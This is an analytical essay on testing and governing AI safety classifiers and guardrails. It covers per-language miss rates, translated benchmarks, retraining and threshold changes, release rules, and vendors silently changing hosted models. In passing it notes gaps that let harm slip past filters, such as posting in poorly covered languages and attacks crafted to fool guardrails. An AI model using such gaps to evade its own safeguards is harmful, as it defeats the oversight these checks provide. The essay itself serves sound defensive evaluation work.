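A period without alarms is much weaker evidence. It may justify leaving the current precautions unchanged until the next scheduled test, but it should not count as a passed test or allow the owner to postpone one. The owner could estimate the monitor's coverage by replaying past incidents. If the monitor would have detected six of the last ten rises in the miss rate, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. The next rise may also differ in kind from all ten, especially if an attacker causes it.

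The monitor also needs periodic testing. The owner can replay old traffic with known harmful messages added, including some in ordinary wording, and record how many are needed to raise an alarm. In the invented community, if the monitor raises an alarm only after 2,000 new fraud messages in a week, the performance standard should state that figure, so that nobody assumes a week without an alarm had no new fraud.

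## Does the classifier work equally well in every language?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 92% of the harmful messages on a service are in English and 8% are in other languages. The classifier catches 95% of the English ones and 50% of the others. Its overall recall is

$$0.92 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.50 = 0.914$$

or 91.4%, which passes a limit of 90%. Out of every 1,000 harmful messages, however, the classifier misses 46 in English and 40 in the other languages, so nearly half of its misses come from 8% of the harmful messages. With a recall of 98% in English, it would pass even if it caught nothing in any other language.

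The average also holds only if senders keep to their usual language. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with social media users in North and East Africa, South Asia and South America. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua often went unmoderated. For anyone who can switch languages, the relevant miss rate is the one in the language where the classifier performs worst.

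### Why performance differs

The usual explanation for weaker performance in some languages is too little training data. These "low-resource" languages can still have many speakers. CDT counts Maghrebi Arabic (about 100 million speakers), Tamil and Swahili (about 80 million each), and Quechua (about 10 million) as low-resource. English accounts for about 64% of websites, although only 16% of people speak it.

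Word splitting adds to the problem. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common character sequences. If developers built the vocabulary mainly from English text, a common English word is a single token, while a Tamil or Amharic word may break into many fragments that mean little on their own. A message in Tamil or Amharic then uses more of the classifier's input limit than the same message in English, so the classifier may not process the end of a long message.

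People also write differently online than in formal documents. CDT's interviewees described Arabic written in Latin letters, Tamil mixed with English, and Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Kiswahili popular with young adults. But much of the Tamil training text comes from government documents and classical literature. Quechua has several varieties, and even speakers of the same variety spell words differently.

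Some errors come from a lack of local knowledge. In Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, people commonly say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the metro) to express frustration. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most guardrails flag the phrase as self-harm. Conversely, former Quechua moderators told CDT that they had left harmful posts up because their Spanish-language policy had no equivalent for the words in them.

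More data may not help if it covers the wrong harms. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared hate speech detection across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Detection was better where research datasets covered the groups that people there attacked (a correlation of 0.76). Detection performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data, though twelve cases are too few to rule out a relationship.

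Finally, a company can't measure a gap in a language without people who can label messages in that language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues built a test for seven Southeast Asian countries, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), but found no qualified annotators for Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor. Automated checks are no substitute for these annotators. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual guardrail, used a language model to check whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate.

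### Measured gaps

Chua and colleagues collected 1,341 Singlish messages from local forums and automated attacks on guardrails. They had a language model translate the messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples from professional translators to keep the slang and hostility. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for six of the 13 guardrails tested.

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
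|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

About 77% of the messages are harmful, which lets us estimate miss rates from these scores. AWS Bedrock missed over 99% of the harmful Tamil messages and between 35% and 50% of the harmful Singlish ones. WildGuard missed at least 98% in Tamil and between 15% and 35% in Singlish. The high share of harmful messages also makes the best results look better than they are, since a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 of 86.7, higher than any score in the table.

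Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish, possibly because the Singlish test was harder than the others. About a fifth of the messages came from automated attacks meant to fool existing guardrails in Singlish, including an earlier version of Llama Guard.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails in ten African languages. Health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions in English. Language models turned these questions into policies and into conversations that followed or broke those policies, and Google Translate translated both. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the guardrails.

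| Guardrail | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |

Every classifier except PolyGuard did worse outside English. When everything was in an African language, the error rate, counting both misses and false alarms, ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja test had only 39 conversations, so for a single model, a measured error rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 59%.

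The HateDay study avoided translation by labelling random tweets from one day in September 2022. If human reviewers checked the 10% of tweets with the highest scores from the best public model, they would miss 10% to 30% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries, but 60% in Turkish. The study tested models available in August 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 guardrails on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and found that a prompt's subject affected scores more than its language. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores averaged only 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English. But they were about 36 points lower for requests that required knowledge of local taboos than for general requests, even in English.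 Part of this drop may come from the measure, because random guessing scores only the percentage of items that are harmful, and the researchers lowered that percentage by counting borderline requests as safe. When guardrails judged answers instead of requests, borderline cases counted as harmful, and the drop was 21 points.

A score that covers all thresholds can also hide a threshold at which the classifier is useless. ShieldGemma 2B scored 47 on the answers about local taboos in regional languages. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which require a fixed threshold, for the same answers. At that threshold, ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 0 and no false alarms in any of the seven countries, so it caught essentially nothing.

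Language models aren't always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models refused harmful requests in ten languages without a separate classifier. In 22 of 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. This is less common than it sounds, because the 61 configurations are variants of only about 16 models, and 16 of those 22 configurations belong to the Grok family. It is still a reason to measure each language instead of assuming which one is weakest.

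### Why translated tests can mislead

Most multilingual safety tests are translated from English, and several of their weaknesses make the performance gap between languages look smaller than it is. Translation models tend to turn rude, abbreviated messages into polite standard prose, which is probably closer to what the classifier saw in training. Chua and colleagues found that standard translation tools often sanitise toxic text or mistranslate slang. A translated test also contains only harms that someone first described in English, so it is unlikely to include caste slurs or a local election rumour.

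A classifier trained on translations may do especially well on translated tests. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi only in its own script, so a test made the same way would not show how the classifier handles the Hindi that many people type in Latin letters.

Tests may also leave out the hardest languages. Abdullahi and colleagues planned to cover eleven languages but excluded Tumbuka because the translations were unusable. Quality checks reduced the Igbo test from 388 conversations to 98. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research showing that models can look better on the low-resource languages most common in benchmarks than on a broader set of such languages.

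Bad translation can also exaggerate the measured gap between languages. If a translator turns a threat into a harmless sentence that keeps the label "harmful", the test counts a miss when the classifier correctly lets it through. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts became in another language, but severe mistranslations caused some of the largest differences. A native speaker should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone retrains the classifier on it.

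### A limit, a sample and an owner for each language

Offshore companies set barrier requirements for each area of a platform, because a gas detector in the living quarters can't find a leak among the compressors. A classifier's standard should likewise set a miss-rate limit for each language and kind of harm. Some languages need more than one limit. Tamil, for example, needs one for text in its own script and another for text in Latin letters. Messages in mixed or unidentified languages should form a separate group, or no limit will cover them. EU law requires some accuracy figures by language, but only for the EU's official languages.

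Each language also needs its own limit on false alarms. In CDT's survey of 562 frequent social media users, 58% of Tamil speakers said platforms had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of Kiswahili speakers. These figures are a reason to measure false alarms, but they don't show how common false alarms are, because some of the removals may have been correct.

Under the barrier owner, each language also needs its own owner who can read it, or who works closely with someone who can.

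The main cost is labelling. Suppose the invented community from the second section operates in English and nine other languages, and those nine together account for 8% of its harmful messages. Its monthly test uses 400 harmful messages for each of three categories. If the test messages have the same mix of languages as the traffic, only 32 per category are in the nine other languages, or three or four per language. The table compares this plan with two others.

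| Plan (invented example) | Harmful test messages a month |
|---|---|
| 400 per category, all languages together | 1,200 |
| 400 per category in each of ten languages | 12,000 |
| 400 per category in the three largest languages, 30 in the other seven | 4,230 |

Thirty messages are rarely enough to confirm that a language meets a 10% limit, but they can reveal a large gap. Suppose five or more misses out of 30 trigger a full test. A language with a 50% miss rate will almost certainly trigger the full test, and a language with a 20% miss rate will do so about three times in four. With a 5% miss rate, the chance of an unnecessary full test is below 2%.

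Finding enough real messages may be impossible for the rarest harms. The community receives 40 grooming messages a day, about three of them in the nine smaller languages combined. That is about 11 a month per language, so it would take almost three months to collect 30 in each, even if staff found every one. Native speakers will have to write most of the test messages.

Random sampling is expensive even for more common harms. For HateDay, three people labelled each of 20,000 tweets per language or country, and found between 31 hateful tweets (Kenya) and 430 (India). At those rates, finding 400 hateful tweets would require labelling about 258,000 tweets for Kenya and 19,000 for India. Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators $18 an hour. At that wage, if three annotators labelled each tweet and each worked at 200 tweets an hour (an invented figure), the labelling would cost about $70,000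 for Kenya and $5,000 for India. Stratifying the sample by classifier score saves the least money in languages where the scores are poor.

### Closing the gap

**A separate threshold** for each language in which the classifier performs poorly is the easiest remedy to try. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guardrails had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. Lowering the threshold only in those languages avoids extra false alarms in the others. It won't help if harmful and harmless messages in a language get similar scores.

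**Translating messages into English before classification** lets a company use its best-tested classifier for every language. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a 2023 study in which a carefully adapted version of this approach was competitive with training a model on one language and applying it to others. The content in that study had originally been translated from English, which probably makes it easy to translate back.

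Translation is least reliable for lower-resource languages, where companies need it most. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested how well models translate text through a series of languages. The best model scored 91 for high-resource languages and 75 for African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored only 44. Translation models may also refuse to translate harmful text. HaloGuard's developers found one such refusal, in Swahili, stored in their training data as a harmless message.

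A translator placed before the classifier is part of the barrier, so its errors affect the barrier's performance. If it preserves the meaning of 80% of harmful messages and the English classifier catches 95% of those, the combined recall is 76%, assuming the classifier misses the other 20%. One social media company told CDT that it sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised many of the language technology researchers CDT interviewed, who thought the translation tools weren't ready.

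**Multilingual training** avoids this extra step. Qwen3Guard scored evenly across Singapore's four languages, which shows that the approach can work, but its F1 fell from 64 in English to 42 in the African languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a variant that groups 100 languages into clusters and trains on only 13 high-resource ones, with the expectation that similar languages will also benefit. An owner would still have to test each language to confirm that it does.

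Training on translations can also cause new errors. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The developers fixed this by translating matching harmless examples too. But when translated harmless examples made up about two thirds of the training data, the classifier caught less harm in English. The models that write training data may also be weak in the same languages as the classifier, which is why Sangfor's automated updates failed on an attack in a low-resource language.

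Guardrails that read a written policy with each message may work better if the policy stays in English. In the UbuntuGuard test, keeping it in English raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 from 52 to 81, but DynaGuard did better with a translated policy.

**Local experts** can supply what translation leaves out, including new slang, local targets and examples of harmless use. Telling a model to consider local norms is less effective. Tasawong and colleagues found that this instruction raised scores on Southeast Asian prompts by 7.3 points for a model trained on a lot of text from the region, but slightly lowered them for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. CDT found that researchers in all four language communities it studied had built datasets and tools, but few companies seemed to use them.

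The best example in CDT's study is JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that assigns moderators to content in their native language and follows each country's norms. It has about three million users, and CDT questions whether the approach would work on a much larger platform. Other companies often expect one moderator to cover a whole region, so a Tunisian moderator may have to judge posts in Gulf dialects.

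Local judgement can also restrict legitimate speech. CDT warns that rules adapted to national norms may suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues. Experts from the same country may also disagree. Some of Tasawong and colleagues' annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe. The company must therefore decide for each language whose judgement to follow, and users need a way to appeal.

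**Declaring a language unprotected** is the honest option when none of these remedies meets the limit, or when nobody can measure whether they do. A social network could then take the same precautions for that language as it would after a breach, and a language model provider could switch off its riskiest features in that language.

Blocking a language entirely would cut off millions of harmless users because of a gap in the company's testing, and a public list of unprotected languages would help attackers choose one. But Quechua speakers found the gap in their language without a list, so secrecy offers limited protection. The company could tell its staff and business customers which languages lack protection, and tell the public which ones it has tested.

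## What must be tested again after retraining or a threshold change?

Most remedies for a language the classifier handles poorly involve changing the classifier, which can worsen its performance elsewhere, as HaloGuard's developers found. Process plants face the same risk whenever engineers alter equipment. They therefore use a procedure called management of change, which requires each modification to be formally reviewed, tested and approved before use.

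### How a chemical plant manages a change

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, introduced its rule on managing changes to a plant in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for changes to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before each change, the company must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it affects, the time it needs and who has to authorise it.

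The rule requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including at least one employee who knows the process, to carry out the plant's hazard analysis. It does not specify who must approve a change, but a change to a classifier needs a similar mix of people, for example an engineer who knows the model, a reviewer who reads its flags every day, and the barrier owner, who gives the final approval.

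If the change is big enough to alter the plant's safety documentation, a pre-startup safety review must confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place and the operators are trained before hazardous chemicals enter the process. The American version of IEC 61511, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, also requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve changes" to automatic safety systems.

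A change can be to a company's organisation or staffing as well as its equipment. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, addressed how OSHA's rule applies to such changes. Halving the number of people who review a classifier's flags is one example, even if the model stays the same.

### Can a retrained model be a replacement in kind?

Both texts exempt a "replacement in kind". OSHA's rule defines this as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, and the American version of IEC 61511 adds "like for like". An engineering course from PDHonline explains that swapping a worn-out part for a similar one does not affect earlier safety studies, so nobody has to repeat them.

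OSHA's definition, read literally, could cover a retrained classifier that meets the specification, such as a miss rate below 10%. But someone has to test the new version to find out whether it meets the specification, and the exemption is supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

Error rates also describe a classifier much less completely than materials and pressure ratings describe a valve. Two classifiers can each miss 40 of the same 400 test messages and have only 10 misses in common. The old attack tests and coverage estimates describe weaknesses that the new version may not have and omit others that it does. Even for valves, SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* challenges the common assumption that matching materials and ratings are enough.

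The exemption suits an exact copy of the model file on another server, with the same threshold and text preprocessing. A retrained model is always a change, even if the only new training data is last week's examples, but it doesn't always need as much testing as a completely new classifier.

### The minimum for each kind of change

The table lists suggested minimum tests for a company to run before it releases each kind of change. The same minimums apply when a vendor makes the change.

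| Change | What it can damage | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on a new server | The installation | Rerun stored messages and compare the scores |
| Threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | Both error rates for every category and language, and the reviewers' workload. If the threshold rises, also the attack test |
| New training data | Older categories and the meaning of scores | Both error rates for every category and language at a newly set threshold, plus past incidents and known disguises |
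| New base model | Anything | Every requirement in the standard, including attacks by outside testers and a new list of shared parts |
| Policy definition | The labels | Relabel the test messages, then measure the existing model and any retrained one |
| Preprocessing | The text that reaches the model | Both error rates through the live route, with long, disguised and mixed-language messages, plus response time |
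| Number or training of reviewers | The response to flags | Review times, and accuracy on known test messages |

New training data usually changes the classifier's scores. A score of 0.8 from the new version may correspond to 0.7 from the old one, so keeping the old threshold can have the same effect as moving it. The company should first set the threshold that gives the permitted false-alarm rate on recent harmless messages, and then measure how many harmful messages the new version misses at that threshold.

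Preprocessing, such as removing invisible characters and cutting off long messages, is easy to overlook because it happens before the model runs. If engineers halve the maximum length to save money, the model no longer receives the second half of a message at the old limit. A test that feeds short messages directly into the model would not detect this change.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

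A threshold change needs a review even though it takes seconds and leaves the model untouched. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million items a day, 1,000 of them harmful. To reduce its reviewers' workload, the company raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.2%.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
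| Harmful items caught | 900 | 780 |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 220 |
| Total flags | 10,890 | 2,778 |
| Precision | 8% | 28% |

The reviewers' workload falls by about three quarters and precision more than triples, but the classifier now misses more than twice as many harmful items. It raises 7,992 fewer false alarms and misses 120 more harmful items, or about 67 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. That might be acceptable for spam but not for threats, so the company must check the misses in each category separately.

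Re-testing after raising the threshold takes little work because a higher threshold creates no new flags. If the company has stored the scores of recent labelled items, it can calculate both error rates at the new threshold without running the model again. These items must include enough harmful ones with scores between the old and new thresholds, since the classifier will start to miss those.

A higher threshold can still make the barrier as a whole safer. Suppose the reviewers can read only 3,000 flags a day, they choose them at random, and the service releases whatever they don't reach. At the old threshold they would find about 248 of the 900 harmful items. At the new one they can read every flag and stop all 780. However, the company could get the same benefit at the old threshold if the reviewers read the highest-scoring flags first.

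### Updates that lose old cases

Retraining can improve a classifier on average and still lose cases that the old version caught. Software engineers call this a regression. For two versions tested on the same messages,

$$\text{new misses} = \text{old misses} - \text{fixed} + \text{lost}$$

Suppose the old version misses 40 of 400 messages and the new one misses 32. The update may have fixed 8 misses and introduced none, or fixed 30 and introduced 22. The miss rate falls from 10% to 8% in both cases, so the company can only tell which happened by comparing the two versions message by message.

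*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, on the same 300 patients. The versions gave different results for 10 patients. The published error rates imply that the new version corrected eight of the old version's errors and made two new ones.

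Classifiers often get worse at recognizing older threats when developers train them only on the newest one. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained guardrails on five kinds of threat, one after another. Overall, the guardrails became worse at naming the right category of harm, though they may still have flagged some of the messages they miscategorized.

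Mo and colleagues propose RouteGuard, in which a separate small model, or expert, handles each kind of threat and a router decides which experts see a message. To add a threat, developers train a new expert, leave the existing ones unchanged, and update the router on a 20% sample of data from all the threats. This better preserved performance on the older categories. Without updates, the largest RouteGuard was only slightly better than the best single model on the researchers' own benchmark, with an average F1 across categories of 71.0 compared with 70.5.

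When the router changes, the owner must test every old category through it again, even if the experts haven't changed. An unchanged expert gives the same answer to the same message, but the new router may not send it that message. If a cyberattack request looks harmless, for example, the router can send it to no expert at all, and the cyberattack expert has no chance to catch it.

A company should also keep every confirmed incident as a permanent regression test, because attackers can retry an old jailbreak with almost no effort. The testers should add new variants of these incidents, since the engineers have probably trained the classifier on the originals. Before release, the company should explain any case that the old version caught and the new one misses.

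### Sangfor's release rule

Ming and colleagues give the exact rule that Sangfor's automated system uses to decide whether a new version of its guardrail is ready:

$$F_1^{\text{new}} \geq 95 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta^{\text{prior}} \leq 5$$

The first term is the F1 score on the new threat. The second is the largest drop in F1 on any earlier threat, compared with the previous version. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training data. In the remaining cases, it trains the model for an extra round, penalising misses more heavily than false alarms, and then tests it again.

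The rule has several strengths. Sangfor set the limits in advance, and the second condition depends on the worst result among earlier threats instead of the average. Sangfor also trains each version from the original base model on all the data it has kept, so it can discard a bad version without affecting the next one.

However, misses can rise sharply while F1 drops only five points. Suppose the test set for an earlier threat has 400 harmful and 400 harmless messages, and the old version misclassifies 16 of each, for an F1 of 96. If false alarms stay the same, the new version can miss 52 harmful messages and still pass, which would raise the miss rate from 4% to 13% in a single update.

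Losses can also accumulate, because the rule compares each version only with the one before. Six drops of five points would take F1 from 97 to 67 without breaking the rule. In a mild example from Sangfor's results, F1 on a set of attacks in classical Chinese fell from 97.3 after the third update to 94.6 after the fourth and 93.1 after the fifth, before recovering to 94.0.

The rule covers only threats that Sangfor has already identified. In the role play update, the extra round of training improved F1 on all five threats learned so far, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical notation, which Sangfor had not yet dealt with.

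A better rule would limit the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. It would also require comparing the new version with both the previous version and a fixed reference version, using the confidence interval to allow for chance. Testers should also check whether the messages that the new version no longer catches share a disguise that someone could reuse.

### Approving changes in advance

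A full review of every weekly retraining would be unworkable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for AI medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a range of future changes and their tests with its application, and can then make those changes without applying again.

The FDA asks for three parts in these plans, both in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and in the current version of the guidance, from August 2025. The first lists the planned changes. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release updates, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

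According to the 2024 text, a plan can cover retraining on new data, support for other makes of scanner and some adjustments for particular groups of patients. The device's intended use must stay the same. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

The tests must compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original would reveal losses that Sangfor's rule allows to accumulate. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set that they use repeatedly.

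One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a threshold change. A manufacturer wants to retrain a hospital monitor that warns when patients are becoming unstable, so that it raises fewer false alarms. The plan allows this only if the monitor's sensitivity (recall) stays within a set margin of the original device's. In a variation, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no tests for it.

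Fibresolve's update followed such a plan, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The new version's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than the old one's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The update therefore passed, although the data don't establish that the new version is better. The same margin would be too generous for many filters, since it could let a 10% miss rate approach 20%. The test also used records from 300 patients collected between 2005 and 2018, and testing a filter on messages that old would reveal little about how it performs on current traffic.

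Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, and the researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Use may be growing, since the consultancy Innolitics counts 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025 (10%) in its *2025 Year in Review*. The EU AI Act also makes an exception for changes that a provider defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

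A content filter's owner could write a similar plan without a regulator. For the invented community in the second section, the plan might permit weekly retraining on new examples with the same base model, and small threshold changes that keep every category within its limit. A new base model or a new category of harm would need a full review. Someone outside the classifier team should approve the plan, because the team has an interest in easy tests.

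### Quick release or full verification?

Full testing takes time, during which a known gap stays open. Let *h* be the number of harmful messages that get through the gap each day, and *D* the number of days by which full testing delays the fix. Let *p* be the chance that a quick test overlooks a regression, *r* the extra misses per day from that regression, and *L* the days until somebody finds it. Judged only by the number of misses, a quick release is better if

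$$hD > p\,r\,L$$

Suppose a new jailbreak lets through 50 messages a day, and full testing takes 13 days longer than a quick test. Waiting for the full test causes 650 misses. If there is a 10% chance that the quick test overlooks a regression that lets through 40 messages a day until the next monthly test, releasing after the quick test results in 120 misses on average. Completing the full test right after release, instead of waiting for the monthly one, reduces this to 52. But if the jailbreak lets through only two messages a day, waiting causes 26 misses, fewer than 52, so the company should finish testing first. It should also wait if the likely regression involves a much more serious harm than the jailbreak does.

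**Running both versions** avoids this choice. If the company flags a message whenever either version does, the update can't lose anything the old version caught. This takes more computing and produces more false alarms. In the invented community, two versions that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages could together produce about 2,000 false flags a day. With roughly 900 correct flags, the total would exceed the reviewers' limit of 2,500 unless many of the false flags overlap. The company could still use both versions for grooming alone.

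**Shadow running** means that the new version scores live traffic while only the old version's decisions take effect. To compare the two, reviewers need to label only the messages on which they disagree. Suppose that in one day the new version flags 300 messages that the old one passes, and 60 of them are harmful. It also passes 200 messages that the old one flags, and 90 of those are harmful. By labeling these 500 messages, the company learns that the new version would have missed 30 more harmful messages that day. It doesn't learn how many harmful messages both versions miss, or how attackers will respond, since they can't yet see the new version's decisions.

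**Staged release** applies the new version to a small share of users first. At 1% of the community's traffic, a large increase in false alarms would show up within hours, but a higher miss rate for grooming would take longer to notice because that share contains only about one grooming message every two or three days. Staging limits the damage from an undetected regression, but it can't replace the labelled tests.

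**Rollback** means returning to the previous version. The FDA asks in its guidance whether manufacturers have criteria for doing so. A classifier's owner should set these criteria before release and save the old model together with its threshold, preprocessing and policy, because the old model with the new threshold would be another untested combination. Rollback also brings back the weakness that the update fixed, so the barrier owner needs a temporary precaution ready, such as holding first messages from adults to children.

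## What can a buyer do when the vendor changes the model?

The invented standard gives the barrier owner authority to refuse an update, but that authority is of little use if the company rents its classifier. The company's software sends each message to a vendor's address, called an endpoint, and receives a score or a verdict. The vendor decides what runs there and may change it without telling anyone.

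### How a service changes under the same name

The vendor can replace the model's weights without changing its name. Many vendors also offer an alias, such as a name ending in "latest", that always points to the newest version, so a buyer who uses it accepts every update in advance.

The vendor can also change the classifier without retraining it, for example by moving the threshold behind a yes-or-no verdict or changing the preprocessing. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, processed only the first 501 characters of each input, and that its documentation did not mention this. A buyer would have had no easy way to notice if the limit had changed. Vendors can also save money by quantizing the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, and this slightly alters the output.

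Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What outsiders have measured

The oldest evidence concerns simple classifiers. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) sent the same test data to commercial services between 2020 and 2022 and found that performance shifted in more than 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. On one set of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose by 4% in a year, but about a fifth of its answers changed. Microsoft's service became much more confident while its accuracy fell slightly, so a buyer who sent only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have sent fewer even though the service was making more mistakes.

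*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%. Critics objected that some of the measured changes were in format rather than ability. For example, the researchers counted code as correct only if it ran exactly as returned, and the June versions made more formatting mistakes. The June score on prime numbers also depends on the share of primes in the test, because that version called almost every number composite. Doing so scores about 50% on a test that is half primes and would score nearly 100% on a test without any.

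A change of format can still disable a barrier. If a buyer's software blocks a message only when the model's reply begins with "unsafe", it will block nothing once a new version begins its replies with "Verdict: unsafe". The study compared two separately dated snapshots of GPT-4, so it shows what can happen when a buyer moves between versions, not that a dated version changed.

Perspective's vendor changed the model without renaming it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore about 100,000 text prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the same outputs also changed a public ranking of 37 language models, moving one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. The newer scores may well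 have been more accurate, since the vendor retrained the service partly to remove biases. But a website that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would have started blocking about half as many of these prompts without changing its own rule.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits mostly cover general language models, which many companies now use as guardrails. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour, for varying periods over more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per monitored endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same.

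Nobody outside the vendors knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked four vendors about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The detection rule was strict, so it probably missed small changes.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public change log of the vendor Together AI, which had redirected requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model twice the size. The requested name included a version number, so a buyer could easily have believed that the model would not change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also reports dramatic changes in the behaviour of ChatGPT models tested through the same interface in mid-August and early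 October.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists both an alias, omni-moderation-latest, and a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the moderation service for offering only the alias. OpenAI explains on the page that dated versions keep behaviour consistent. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so buyers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them.

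Vendors eventually retire dated versions. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire its older text moderation models, and it ended access on 27 October, about six months later.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, is closing the service. Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

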